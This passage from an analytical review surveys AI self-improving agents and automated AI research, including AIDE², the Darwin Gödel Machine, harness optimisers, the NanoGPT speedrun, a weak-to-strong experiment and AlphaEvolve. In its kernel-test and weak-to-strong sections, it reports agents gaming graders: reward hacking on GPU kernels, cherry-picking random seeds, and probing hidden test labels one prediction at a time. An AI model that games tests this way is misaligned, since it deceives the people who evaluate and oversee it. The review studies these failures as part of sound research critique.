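| Version 85 (final) | 1790 ± 9 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 19.9% ± 1.1 | 0.793 ± 0.005 |
| Human-built agent | 1511 ± 35 | 0.708 ± 0.007 | 19.6% ± 1.0 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

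Version 85 beat the starting agent by at least three standard errors on each of the first three benchmarks. Overfitting to the selection tasks can't explain these gains, so the rewrites produced a better agent. But the starting agent was a stripped-down version of an older Weco agent, which made it fairly easy to beat.

The comparison with the human-built agent is less clear. Version 85 led it by nearly eight standard errors on ALE-Bench, by about one on MLE-bench and by almost nothing on FML-bench. On ALE-Bench, the human-built agent scored slightly below the stripped-down starting agent, so two years of engineering had apparently not helped with that kind of problem. On FML-bench, it scored above six outside agents, including Autoresearch and The AI Scientist v2, but the margins between the leading agents were small compared with the random variation between runs.

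WeatherBench 2 was the only benchmark unlike any of the selection tasks. Versions 47 and 85 found the same family of changes to the weather model in every run, while the starting agent and the human-built agent found something comparable in at most one of three runs. This is a real gain in reliability, but it was shown on a single problem that may have only one good answer.

The errors in the table almost certainly include variation between runs but not variation from the choice of tasks. If the MLE-bench error of 0.006 over 22 competitions included both, an agent's percentile would vary by only about 0.03 from one competition to the next, which is implausibly little. The table is therefore a good guide to how agents would score if retested on the same tasks, but a less reliable guide to their scores on new ones.

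Srikanth and colleagues also tested newer models in the starting agent and version 85, raising the budget from $5 to $20 per run. On ALE-Bench, all three models did better in version 85. Gemini 3 Flash scored 1858 in version 85, while the much stronger Claude Fable 5 scored 1796 in the starting agent. The gains were smaller on MLE-bench, where Fable 5's scores in the two agents were within one standard error. A strong model may already do some of what version 85 does for a weak one.

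### What the rewrites changed

The starting agent always worked on its best solution so far, so nearly all its attempts descended from one early draft. Version 85 labels each attempt with one of five strategies, such as "conservative" or "ensemble". It usually chooses the next strategy with a bandit rule, which favours strategies that have scored well but gives a bonus to those it has rarely tried. Every fifth step, it takes the best solution so far and continues it under a different strategy, which helps when the current approach has stopped producing improvements.

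The rewrites also changed the agent's memory. The starting agent put its whole history into each prompt for a new draft or an improvement. Version 85 uses a short summary instead, and adds up to three recurring error messages when at least 15% of its attempts have failed. By the end of a run, Version 85's prompts were 7 times shorter than the starting agent's on MLE-bench and about 50 times shorter on ALE-Bench and FML-bench. Shorter prompts cost less, so the agent can make more attempts. They also prevent runs from ending early because the prompt has outgrown the model's limit, which happened in five of the starting agent's 54 FML-bench runs.

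Some of the outer agent's changes had no effect. For example, it added a rule against submitting a solution that had scored well by luck, but when the researchers replayed the rule on the held-out runs, it never changed which solution was chosen.

Version 85 also includes a patch that repairs the private scoring script for one task. Without the patch, the script failed on every test case if a single case failed. The repair is legitimate, but it can raise a version's grade without improving its research. It may explain part of the rise to 0.778, though not the gains on the other benchmarks.

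### The kernel test

An agent selected for high scores might also get better at exploiting graders. The researchers checked for this with the kernel test from SpecBench, using 38 cases that each pair a GPU kernel with a model-training program. A case counts as reward hacking if the kernel runs more than 2% faster in isolation but crashes in training or keeps less than half of its speed-up there.

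The rate fell from 55% (21 cases) for the starting agent to 39% (15 cases) for version 47 and 32% (12 cases) for version 85. The human-built agent's rate was 39% (15 cases), so version 85 beat it by three cases, which could easily be luck. The fall from 21 to 12 is about two standard errors if the cases are independent, but they may not be, since one kernel can appear with several training programs.

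The rate also depends on how often an agent succeeds. An agent that never made a kernel faster would score 0%, so a falling rate is good news only if the number of kernels that speed up training holds steady or rises. Still, the result is some evidence against the worry that selecting agents by their grades makes agents cheat, at least when the grades come from private data. The researchers don't know which rewrites caused the fall. One candidate is an instruction, added to every prompt that asks for code, to keep the private test in mind and prefer solutions that generalise.

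### The ignition test

Self-improvement can speed up over time only if each improved agent is also better at improving agents. Srikanth and colleagues checked for this with what they call the ignition test. They ran the outer loop six times for 50 steps each, with version 47 as the agent to be improved. Version 47 itself was in charge of three runs, and the human-built agent was in charge of the other three.

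The average final grade was 0.780 with version 47 in charge and 0.782 with the human-built agent. Version 47 got close to its final grade after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the human-built agent, but the researchers call the result inconclusive because each agent had only three runs. The experiment shows that version 47 could do the job without an obvious loss of quality, but not whether the loop can accelerate.

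More runs might not settle it either. In the main run, the human-built agent had also started from version 47 at the halfway point and finished at 0.778. If harness changes can't raise Gemini 3 Flash much above 0.78 on these tasks, even a much better improver would produce an agent that scores about the same. A fairer test would use tasks with more room for improvement and would also compare the final agents on held-out benchmarks, which the researchers say would cost too much.

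*RSI-Env* (2026), an environment where agents can retrain a model as well as edit its harness, includes a case in which the updated agent carried out the next improvement step. The agent first raised its score on SimpleQA, a test of factual questions, from 82% to 85% by editing its harness. The updated agent then wrote 48 training examples, and the retrained model scored 88%. But one sequence can't show whether the old agent would have written worse examples. Elsewhere in the experiments, stronger improvers did not consistently get better results, and gains on the target benchmark sometimes came with losses on others.

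### The Darwin Gödel Machine

A well-known predecessor of AIDE², *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), worked on coding. It builds on the "Gödel machine" that the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described in 2007, a program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the rewrite will help. Real AI systems can't produce such proofs, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* replaced the proof with a test on a coding benchmark.

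Their system starts with one simple coding agent and keeps an archive of its descendants. At each step it picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring. The parent reads the logs of its own failures, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its own code. Any copy that can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent, because a weak version sometimes leads to a strong one.

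After 80 steps, the best agent solved 50% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks it was given, up from 20%. On Polyglot, a set of coding exercises in several programming languages, it went from 14% to 38%. The agents used o3-mini for the Polyglot exercises and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for everything else, so the absolute scores are long out of date.

The Polyglot result shows how much selection can inflate a score. The 38% came from the 50 exercises used to choose the agents, where the gain was 24 points. On the full benchmark, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%, a gain of 16.5 points, so most of the improvement remained. Luck could account for the whole difference between the two gains, because a score of 38% on 50 exercises has a standard error of about 7 points and the system picked the best of many agents.

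The researchers also tested each agent on the other benchmark. The agent selected on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, almost as much as the agent selected on Polyglot. The agent selected on Polyglot made a much smaller gain on SWE-bench, from 20.0% to 24.5%. Perhaps habits learned from fixing bugs in large projects help with short exercises more than habits learned from short exercises help with large projects.

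Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent that gets better at coding also gets better at improving itself, since it improves itself by editing code. In a control run where the original agent made all the changes, progress started well but soon levelled off, which supports the assumption for coding. The assumption is much weaker for an agent with a different kind of task, such as reviewing papers.

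### Better at improving, on a new kind of task

In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) dropped that assumption. Their program contains both an agent that does the task and an improver that edits the program, so the improver can also rewrite itself. They ran it on two kinds of task, predicting whether a conference accepted a paper and designing rewards for training a simulated robot. They then tested the resulting improvers on a third kind of task, grading solutions to olympiad maths problems, and gave each improver 50 attempts to build a good grader.

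The original improver had a median gain of 0.0 over five runs, while the evolved improvers gained 0.630. Transferring the improver without the agent it had built for the earlier tasks gave a gain of 0.620, while transferring only that agent gave 0.100. Improvers from a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that the researchers had adapted by hand to the first two tasks gained 0.0. The successful improvers had come to use general methods, such as recording scores and writing notes on what had worked.

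This is better evidence of improvement at improving than the ignition test, but the first grader scored 0.0 because its answers were in the wrong format, so an improver could make a large gain just by fixing that. The evolved improvers also lost most of their head start when the researchers let all the improvers keep rewriting themselves. After 200 steps, the evolved ones reached 0.640 and the original reached 0.610, and the difference was not statistically significant. Both scored below an existing human-designed grader, which scored 0.670. Starting from that grader, the system reached 0.700.

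### Gains that don't leave the benchmark

Other groups have tried the same kind of search on a wider range of agents, with mixed results. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi, 2026) applied three optimisers to the same GPT-5.5 agent and tested them on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of computing tasks that an agent does by typing commands. GEPA rewrites the agent's prompt, and Meta Harness edits its code. RELAI-VCL can change either, but rejects any change that breaks a task the agent could already do.

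Each optimiser had 200 trial runs to improve the agent on 12 tasks. The researchers then added 10 new tasks and tested the agents again, before giving each optimiser 200 more runs on all 22. Every agent tried every task twice, so the percentages in the study convert to small numbers of passes:

| Agent | 12 tuned tasks (of 24 tries) | 10 new tasks (of 20) | All 22 after second round (of 44) |
|---|---|---|---|
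| Original | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| GEPA | 17 | 7 | 32 |
| Meta Harness | 16 | 14 | 26 |
| RELAI-VCL | 19 | 13 | 34 |

GEPA scored 70.8% on the tasks it had tuned for and 54.5% on the full set of 22, where the original agent scored 56.8%. The full-set scores differ by one pass in 44 tries. GEPA's prompt is more convincing evidence of overfitting, because it grew from 5 lines to 103 in the first round, mostly with lessons about particular tasks.

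Wang and colleagues conclude that gains compound only when the search itself guards against getting worse on old tasks. Their numbers are too small to support that conclusion, and they work at RELAI, which makes RELAI-VCL. Meta Harness did slightly better than RELAI-VCL on the 10 new tasks, even though it has no such guard. But its total fell from 30 passes to 26 in the second round.

*RRSI* (Xia, Han and colleagues, 2026), a larger comparison by a team mostly at Google, found a clearer pattern. The researchers used five optimisers to tune the same agent, running Claude Opus 4.8, on 120 legal tasks. They then tested the tuned agents on 40 other legal tasks and on three benchmarks of other office work. The table shows the change from the original agent, in points.

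| Optimiser | Tuned legal tasks | New legal tasks | Other benchmarks (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-Harness | +3.6 | +2.3 | +1.0 |
| HarnessX | +2.4 | +2.2 | 0.0 |
| TTHE | +1.7 | +1.6 | −1.7 |
| AHE | +1.3 | +1.8 | −0.5 |
| RRSI | +1.1 | +2.3 | +4.0 |

All five agents kept most or all of their gain on new legal tasks, so adaptive overfitting was mild. But four of them gained little or nothing on other kinds of tasks, which testing only on new tasks from the same benchmark would not have revealed.

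RRSI, the team's own method, restricts the search. It allows fewer edits per version as the run goes on, rejects edits that mention particular tasks, discounts gains smaller than the noise, and removes parts that have stopped helping. Without these restrictions, the score on the selection tasks was 2.3 points higher, but the average on the other benchmarks fell from 43.6 to 40.3, close to the original agent's 39.7. So a version that gains less on the selection tasks can do better on other benchmarks.

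*SelfImprove-Bench* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured how gains fade with distance from the selection tasks. It used games instead of research tasks because a program can generate endless new games at a chosen difficulty. The researchers ran three self-improvement methods on each of six practice games, giving 18 method-game pairs. Scores rose in 16 pairs on new rounds of the same difficulty, in 14 on harder rounds, and in 9 on a different game that called for a similar skill. One method, from *Hyperagents*, can rewrite its own improver, but none of the 915 changes kept across the three methods did so.

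### How many tasks a fair comparison needs

Many of these experiments use too few tasks to detect the gains they are meant to measure. When two agents try the same tasks, the average per-task difference in their scores estimates the gain. The standard error of this estimate is σ/√*n*, where σ is the standard deviation of the differences and *n* is the number of tasks.

Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none, so the average has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. They also want a good chance, usually 80%, of detecting a gain that is really there. This is the power of the test, and it requires the true gain δ to lie another 0.84 standard errors above that threshold. So δ has to equal 2.8 standard errors, which gives

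*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

For a gain of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.2, *n* is 7.84 × 0.04 / 0.0025, or about 125 tasks. A gain of 0.025 requires four times as many, about 500.

The four held-out benchmarks for AIDE² had 10, 22, 18 and 1 tasks. When the differences between two agents' scores have a standard deviation of 0.2 across tasks, a test on 22 tasks can reliably detect only gains of about 0.12 or more. Version 85 led the human-built agent by 0.014 on MLE-bench. The differences usually vary more on tasks that an agent either passes or fails. If their standard deviation is 0.4, the 22 tasks from Terminal-Bench can reliably detect only gains of about 24 points or more. RELAI-VCL led the original agent by 16 points before the second round.

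Repeating each task helps by averaging out luck between runs, but it doesn't remove real differences in which agent suits which task. Suppose the standard deviation of 0.2 combines 0.16 from luck and 0.12 from real differences (their squares add). Running every task four times as often would halve the standard deviation from luck and cut the number of tasks needed from 125 to about 65. Even with unlimited runs, the researcher would need about 45 tasks.

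### Matched budgets and strong baselines

Even a large enough test can mislead if one agent uses more resources than another, because extra attempts raise the best score. Researchers therefore have to decide what to hold equal. They usually choose the number of attempts, but this can be very unfair.

In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) compared evolutionary search, in which a language model keeps modifying its best programs, with simply asking the model for many independent programs. They replayed 600 runs of three evolutionary methods on five tasks. Matching the number of attempts, as is usual, gave evolutionary search about six times as many tokens. After the researchers matched tokens instead and removed programs that exploited the scorer, evolutionary search won by 5% or less in 12 of 15 comparisons. In the other three,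 all on one task, it still led by 23% to 28%.

The ranking of methods can change with the budget, so comparing them at one matched budget isn't always enough. *Evolution or Illusion?* (2026), an earlier study by the same team at IBM, found that on one task the method that looked worst with a single starting point was the best with forty.

AIDE² mostly handles this well. On three of the held-out benchmarks, each agent had the same dollar budget, so version 85 benefited from its cheaper prompts, as it would in real use. On FML-bench, each agent got 100 steps regardless of cost, so shorter prompts did not allow extra attempts. This may be one reason version 85 only matched the human-built agent there.

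Xia and colleagues let all five optimisers try the same number of candidate versions, but the finished agents used different amounts of computing. The original agent used 1.56 million tokens per attempt, the RRSI agent 2.42 million and the AHE agent 3.82 million. The researchers acknowledge that some of the gain comes from this extra computing. One could measure how much by also giving the original agent 2.42 million tokens, for example by letting it try twice and pick the better answer.

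The choice of baseline matters as much as the budget. Almost any successor will look good next to an agent that can't produce an answer in the right format or that crashes when its prompt gets too long. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) compared purpose-built evolution systems with two simple methods of sampling programs from a language model, under equal budgets in four areas. In every setting, at least one of the simple methods matched or beat a purpose-built system. Xu and colleagues' self-improved agents did better against ordinary coding agents, winning on five of the six games and losing to Claude Code on the other.

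The most useful baseline missing from AIDE² is a search that does not build on earlier rewrites. The outer agent could write 99 separate rewrites of the starting agent, and the system could pick the best using the same grade and budget. If that agent did as well as version 85 on the held-out benchmarks, the gains would come from trying many rewrites and keeping a good one. If it did clearly worse, the gains would come from building each rewrite on the last.

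## Whether methods found by AI work at larger scale and in deployed systems

Research agents nearly always search for methods on small problems, because training a small model takes minutes and training a large one can take months. AI companies want to use these methods in their large models and in systems they already run. A gain can hold on new tasks of the same size, as some gains from self-improving agents do, but still disappear on a model a thousand times larger.

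### Why a small-scale gain can vanish

Tuning is one reason a method may not work at larger scale. Every training method has settings, such as the learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the model, and the best values usually depend on the model's size. Garry's List reproduces the log of an autoresearch run in which the agent kept 15 of 83 changes, most of them new values for a setting. One change halved the batch, the amount of text the model processes before each update, so that the model could make more updates in five minutes. A company that trains on thousands of chips at once usually needs large batches to keep them all in use, so this change may be useless to it.

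A second problem is that short training runs, such as autoresearch's five-minute runs, favour changes that only speed up early learning. A method's effect can also shrink or reverse as models grow. As an invented example, suppose an existing method leaves an avoidable error of 100 / *C*^0.10, where *C* is the computing power spent on training, and a new method leaves 90 / *C*^0.08. The new method's error is 10% lower at *C* = 1 and 6% lower at *C* = 10. The two methods tie at about *C* = 194, and at *C* = 10,000 the new method's error is 8% higher. A method can therefore pass a test at ten times the original scale and still be the wrong choice for a large model.

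Small-scale searches can also miss good methods. In the weak-to-strong experiment described below, ideas that relied on reinforcement learning or on learning from examples in the prompt mostly failed because the small models weren't capable enough to benefit from them.

### Autoresearch on a larger model

Karpathy's autoresearch found changes that also worked on a larger model. In March 2026, he let it run on a small language model for two days. According to Fortune (2026), the agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that helped. Karpathy then applied all 20 to a larger but still fairly small model, which trained about 11% faster. gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026) adds that the first model had a depth of 12 and the second a depth of 24. The larger model matched GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, after 1.80 hours of training instead of 2.02.

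Luck is a poor explanation for this, because changes that had only appeared to help by chance would not make a second model train faster. But doubling the depth is a modest increase in scale, and the 11% is the combined effect of all 20 changes. Some of them may do nothing on the larger model, or even slow it down, while others make up the difference.

A simpler method might also have found these changes with fewer resources. *AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which autoresearch's edits behaved like a search over settings and did worse than CMA-ES and TPE, two older algorithms that tune numbers without a language model. The 11% saving is useful either way, but it is weak evidence that an agent can invent training methods.

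### The NanoGPT speedrun

Prime Intellect, a company that trains AI models, ran a much larger search on one track of the NanoGPT Speedrun. Entrants on this track try to reach a target validation error in as few training steps as possible. The rules fix the data and the model, which has 124 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Entrants can change the optimizer (the rule that turns errors into updates) and related settings.

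Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two weeks of work by Codex with GPT-5.5 and Claude Code with Opus 4.7. The agents made about 10,000 runs, which took about 14,000 hours on H200 chips. Claude reached the target in 2,930 steps and Codex in 2,950, compared with 2,990 for the human baseline.

Claude's final recipe kept only about nine changes, more than half of them to settings. The agents tended to add parts and rarely checked whether the old ones still helped. When the company had Claude remove parts one at a time and retune some settings, the record improved by about 20 steps, a third of its final lead over the human baseline.

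The agents also depended heavily on human ideas. In one round, Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, and neither agent could improve on the baseline. Claude's best recipe used Contra-Muon, an optimizer variant that Claude found among other people's public entries after Prime Intellect restarted the agent.

In August 2026, Prime Intellect repeated the exercise without internet access. *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* covers 153 runs by 18 models, all starting from a recipe that needed 3,290 steps. Claude Fable 5 cut this to 2,726 steps, Claude Opus 5 to 2,920 and GPT-5.6 Sol to 3,042. The best result claimed by a human was 2,600. To set a record, a recipe had to pass a strict threshold on the average of eight runs, so luck explains little of these gains.

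GPT-5.5 reached 2,950 steps in May with access to human entries, but only 3,234 in August. Its best August run lasted about a day, so lack of time may explain part of the difference. Newer models did far better on their own, but even Fable 5 produced no fundamentally new method. According to Prime Intellect, nearly all the models found similar ideas, and the best ones experimented more carefully, repeating borderline results and retesting ideas that had failed earlier whenever the recipe changed.

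Neither study reports a test on a larger model, and Prime Intellect says it has no strong conviction that such methods scale. The scoring rule gives some reason for doubt because it counts steps rather than time. An optimizer that needs 2% fewer steps would win even if each step took 5% longer. The agents also planned the learning rate for about 3,050 steps and stopped training as soon as the model crossed the target, which suits reaching a target quickly better than it suits a full training run.

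In an analysis of the contest's main track, METR (2026) objects more broadly that what matters when training a model with 124 million parameters is probably very different from what matters above 100 billion, where models often have different architectures.

But one method from the contest did scale. According to 4o4-ai's summary of METR's analysis, the third record introduced the Muon optimizer, and two large Chinese models, GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2, have since been trained with it. People invented Muon, so it isn't evidence about agents, but it shows that a contest on a tiny model can produce a method that is useful for a huge one. Because Muon is a single success from a contest with 77 records, it doesn't show how often this happens.

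### The weak-to-strong experiment

The best-known attempt to apply an AI agent's discovery to a commercial model began with a safety problem. People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are. As a stand-in for this problem, researchers train a strong model on labels from a weaker one, hoping it will learn the task without copying the weaker model's mistakes.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, measured success by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

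PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The student is the strong model after training on the weak model's labels, and the ceiling is the same model trained on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling 80%, the PGR is 0.75.

The teacher had half a billion parameters and the student had four billion, so one training run took less than two hours. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23.

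Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem in parallel. Each had its own workspace and a vague starting direction, such as changing the weight given to different examples. The agents shared findings on a forum and could copy one another's code. They reached 0.97 after five days and 800 agent-hours, at a cost of about $18,000.

The comparison favours the agents because the two people were tuning known methods, while the agents could invent new ones and build on the human versions. Even so, going from 0.23 to 0.97 is a large improvement for $18,000. Human guidance contributed to it. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that agents without separate starting directions soon settled on similar ideas and reached only just under 0.7, about three times the human score.

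The 0.97 is not a clean held-out score either. The agents couldn't see the test labels, but they could submit unlimited predictions and get a PGR back each time. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this made the test set a validation set.

Some agents trained many copies of a model with different random seeds, kept the one that happened to score best and used it to train the next generation. Others worked out hidden labels by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. Anthropic says it detected the cheating and disqualified those entries. Limiting submissions would have helped only if the limit were about ten over hundreds of hours of work, because under looser limits the agents rationed their submissions and cheated anyway.

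Wen and colleagues therefore tried two of the methods on mathematics and programming tasks that were not used in the search. They retuned the settings but left the methods unchanged. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, which was still about twice the human result. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the model worse on code. This second method relied on the strong model's guesses before training, which were much less accurate for code.

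### The trial on Claude Sonnet 4

The researchers then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system and data on which chat answers people find helpful. The method corrects the weak teacher's labels in four steps:

1. It asks the untrained strong model which answer is better, using several phrasings and both orders.
2. It estimates when the teacher is likely to be wrong, partly from how often the two models disagree.
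3. It combines both opinions into a corrected label for each example.
4. It trains the strong model on those labels, then uses the trained model to correct them again.

The best version improved the held-out score by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. The first step had failed because Sonnet 4's untrained preferences were too weak to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that they asked the question badly, by accepting only "A" or "B" as an answer and not letting the model reason first.

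Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but according to the original report, it had reached 0.78 on the small models, while the best method had reached 0.97. The trial gives no evidence that the agents' discoveries work at production scale, but with only one method tested, it is too small to show that they don't. Based on the trial, Wen and colleagues warn that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of particular models and datasets, so they work in a new setting only if it has those features too.

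### Larger models in the follow-up study

Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported better transfer in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026). Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train small models out of ten faults, such as deception, flattery and complying with harmful requests. For each fault, the agents tried to improve scores on three to five benchmarks at once without making the model worse at general tasks.

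For each fault, the researchers then retrained a larger model with a winning method. The larger models had 1.8 to 4.7 times as many parameters, and four of the ten came from a different model family. On a benchmark that the agents had never seen, the retrained model beat the untrained one in all ten cases.

Searching on several benchmarks probably helped, because methods the agents developed on only one did not generalise. The researchers used the unseen benchmark to choose which of the leading methods to test, so the gains are slightly inflated. But they also ran separate simulated conversations that played no part in the choice, and these showed improvement on almost every fault. The largest model in these transfer tests had only 14 billion parameters.

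Chen and colleagues also avoided the problem of scale by searching directly on a large model. They gave an agent running Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, from before most of its safety training. The agent could create training data but not change the training method. It tested more than 50 sets of data in about 60 hours. Training on the best set, which had about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full safety training, closed 72%.

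The agent had been selecting for that score, so 65% somewhat overstates its performance, and the score covers only ten faults. Still, the agent was useful on a production-grade model when it could test its ideas there. Such testing is practical when each test needs a few thousand examples, but much less so for the first stage of training, where a single run can take months.

### AlphaEvolve at Google

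The clearest measurements from deployed systems come from AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind program that searches for better code. A language model proposes changes, an automatic check scores each version, and the program builds on the best ones. Google DeepMind's 2025 white paper describes uses in the company's data centres, model training and chips.

AlphaEvolve improved the rule that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A machine that runs out of memory can't accept more work even if its processors are idle, so a better match between jobs and machines frees capacity. AlphaEvolve searched for a better rule in a simulator that replayed past workloads. Google tested the best one on more recent workloads and then deployed it. It has since recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources.

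For model training, AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide large matrix multiplications into pieces that fit on a chip. Google collected real input sizes, used half for the search, and kept the other half for testing. The resulting matrix multiplication kernels ran 23% faster on average, and Gemini's training time fell by 1%. By Amdahl's law, these kernels must have taken only about 5% of the training time.

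The chip result is weaker. AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit, and Google accepted the change for a forthcoming chip. Google's other design tools found the same saving later in the process, so the company would probably have made it without AlphaEvolve.

Google measured all of this itself, but a 1% saving on the full training run is better evidence of usefulness than a much larger speed-up of an isolated kernel.

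### Benchmarks for new methods

AlphaEvolve improved particular systems, but two benchmarks from 2026 test whether agents can find general methods for training and building AI, as people did with Muon. *MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) sets 140 tasks in 12 areas of machine learning. In each task, the agent has to improve one component, such as an optimizer or the error that training minimises. The benchmark fixes shared settings such as training length. It also limits the model's size, because without a limit agents sometimes scored higher just by making the model bigger.

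Each task tests the method in at least three settings, such as different datasets or model sizes. The task's score is the geometric mean of the scores across these settings, which penalises a method that fails in any one setting. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 average 0.63 but have a geometric mean of 0.43.

Many tasks use smaller models than researchers would in practice. Lyu and colleagues accept a smaller version of a task only if existing methods rank in the same order as in published results. This check is sensible, but it can't guarantee that a new method will keep its rank on a larger model.

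The agents had the code of the best human methods and could run up to three tests before submitting, far fewer than a human researcher would normally run. On a scale where the best human method for each task averaged 42.6, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 36.0, Gemini 3.1 Pro 34.9 and GPT-5.4 27.8. Opus 4.6 beat the human average in two areas, optimisation and robotics. Experts who read the submissions found that most recombined parts of the human methods. New components were rare and usually came with no reason why they should work.

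More searching did not reliably help. When Lyu and colleagues hid one of the three settings and ran heavier searches, scores on the visible settings held steady or rose while the score on the hidden one fell. In another experiment, they gave agents five language-model training tasks and let them divide a computing budget among models of 51 million to 345 million parameters before a final test, much as companies use small runs to plan a large one. Four of the five agents did worse than under the fixed testing schedule, and only GPT-5.4 improved.

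The study dates from May 2026, so it leaves out newer models. Sina, a Chinese news site, reported in August that the makers of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max had published scores on a 30-task version of the benchmark. Scores had risen since the original study but remained far from the maximum.

### Changing how a model learns

Chi and colleagues tested newer models on longer runs. In AI4AI-Bench, an agent gets four hours on one powerful chip to improve the training algorithm in a published research project. It can use a quick proxy score any number of times. The researchers then run the agent's code from scratch for up to 12 hours and score the result with a test that the agent can't use.

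Each of the ten projects has its own measure of success. To combine them, the researchers use a scale on which the project's original algorithm scores 0.1 and a perfect result scores 1.0. The average over 290 attempts by six models was 0.166. Claude Opus 5 did best with 0.250, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 0.191. In 124 attempts, the agent scored below 0.1, meaning it made the algorithm worse or submitted nothing usable.

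The scoring scale makes the agents look weaker than they are. On one task, a perfect score would require a 1.5-billion-parameter model to solve every problem in a hard programming benchmark, which no training algorithm is likely to achieve. Opus 5 clearly beat the original algorithm on average, which is a more informative comparison.

The researchers also had a language model sort the 263 submissions by what they changed. Of these, 141 changed only how the run was carried out, for example its length, its settings or which saved version to keep. The other 122 changed how the model learned, for example the error it minimised or the source of its feedback. These averaged 0.226, compared with 0.126 for the rest. Stronger models made such changes more often, so the changes may not explain the whole difference.

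Some of the most successful changes don't look general. One task was to train a model to solve puzzles by trial and error. The agents that got perfect scores generated many puzzles, computed the best move at each step and trained the model to copy those moves. This method works only when a program can already find the right answer. Without this task, Opus 5's average would fall from 0.250 to about 0.205.

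On another task, the original algorithm shrank a model by deleting some of its weights in a single pass. One agent added a round of further training and cut the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 53.4 to about 13. Much of that gain probably came from the extra training rather than a better way to choose which weights to delete.

AI4AI-Bench shows whether a change that looks good in a short test still helps in a longer run. It doesn't test the same change on a larger model or a second project, so even a high score wouldn't show whether the change works at larger scale.

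### Whether the type of improvement explains the difference

Only some of these results fit the explanation that engineering gains carry over and new training methods don't. AlphaEvolve's kernels and the failed trial on Sonnet 4 fit it. But the kernels that Zhao and colleagues tested were also engineering, and they failed to speed up training in nearly three-quarters of attempts. Muon is a training method, and it works in very large models. The training methods in Chen and colleagues' study also carried over to larger models, though not to very large ones.

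Automatic scoring can't explain the difference either. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) classifies AlphaEvolve, autoresearch, the speedrun and the weak-to-strong experiment all as work that a program can score.

The difference between the conditions of the search and the conditions of use explains these cases better. Google tested its scheduling rule on records of its own workloads and its kernels on sizes that its models needed, so the selected methods were used in nearly the same conditions as in testing. Autoresearch's changes were applied to a model only twice as deep as the one used in the search. The weak-to-strong method moved from a four-billion-parameter model to a commercial one, and the data and training system also changed. Any of those changes could have stopped it from working.

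This explanation rests on a handful of cases, and companies have more reason to publish successes than failures. To test it directly, researchers could measure each change that one search kept, one at a time, on models of several sizes. Testing each of Karpathy's 20 changes once at five model sizes would take about 100 training runs, plus a few without any changes for comparison. If tuned settings lost their effect faster than new optimizers did as models grew, the type of improvement would matter after all.

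## How agents perform on original research questions

In almost every experiment described so far, people chose the question and a program scored the answers. A researcher with an original question has to decide what evidence would settle it, notice when an approach has failed and persuade others that the result matters. No program can score all of that, so evaluators have turned to human judges, beginning with peer reviewers at academic conferences.

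### Peer review as a test

One way to test AI authors is to submit their papers to AI conferences, where reviewers usually don't know who wrote a paper. In 2025 Sakana AI submitted three papers to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Its AI Scientist-v2 system had come up with the ideas, run the experiments and written the text. Kirgis and colleagues report that one paper scored above the acceptance threshold and that Sakana withdrew it by prior agreement. The company Intology reported that ACL, a major conference on language processing, had accepted a paper by its system Zochi for the main proceedings, where standards are higher than at a workshop. People had helped prepare that paper and respond to the reviewers.

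One acceptance in three submissions is compatible with a true success rate from about 1% to 91%. The verdicts are also unreliable. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, another leading conference, sent some submissions to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and the second committee rejected about half of the papers that the first accepted.

Those two figures are consistent. Suppose each committee accepts a quarter of the papers and they disagree about a quarter. Half of the disagreements, or an eighth of all papers, are then papers that only the first committee accepted, so the second committee rejects half of the first's choices. If both committees drew lots at the same acceptance rate, each would reject three-quarters of the other's choices. Peer review therefore does better than a lottery, but a single acceptance is weak evidence of a paper's quality.

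An acceptance is even weaker evidence of capability if readers don't know how many papers the developer submitted. If each paper has a 5% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits 20 has a 64% chance of getting at least one accepted, and can announce it without mentioning the rejections.

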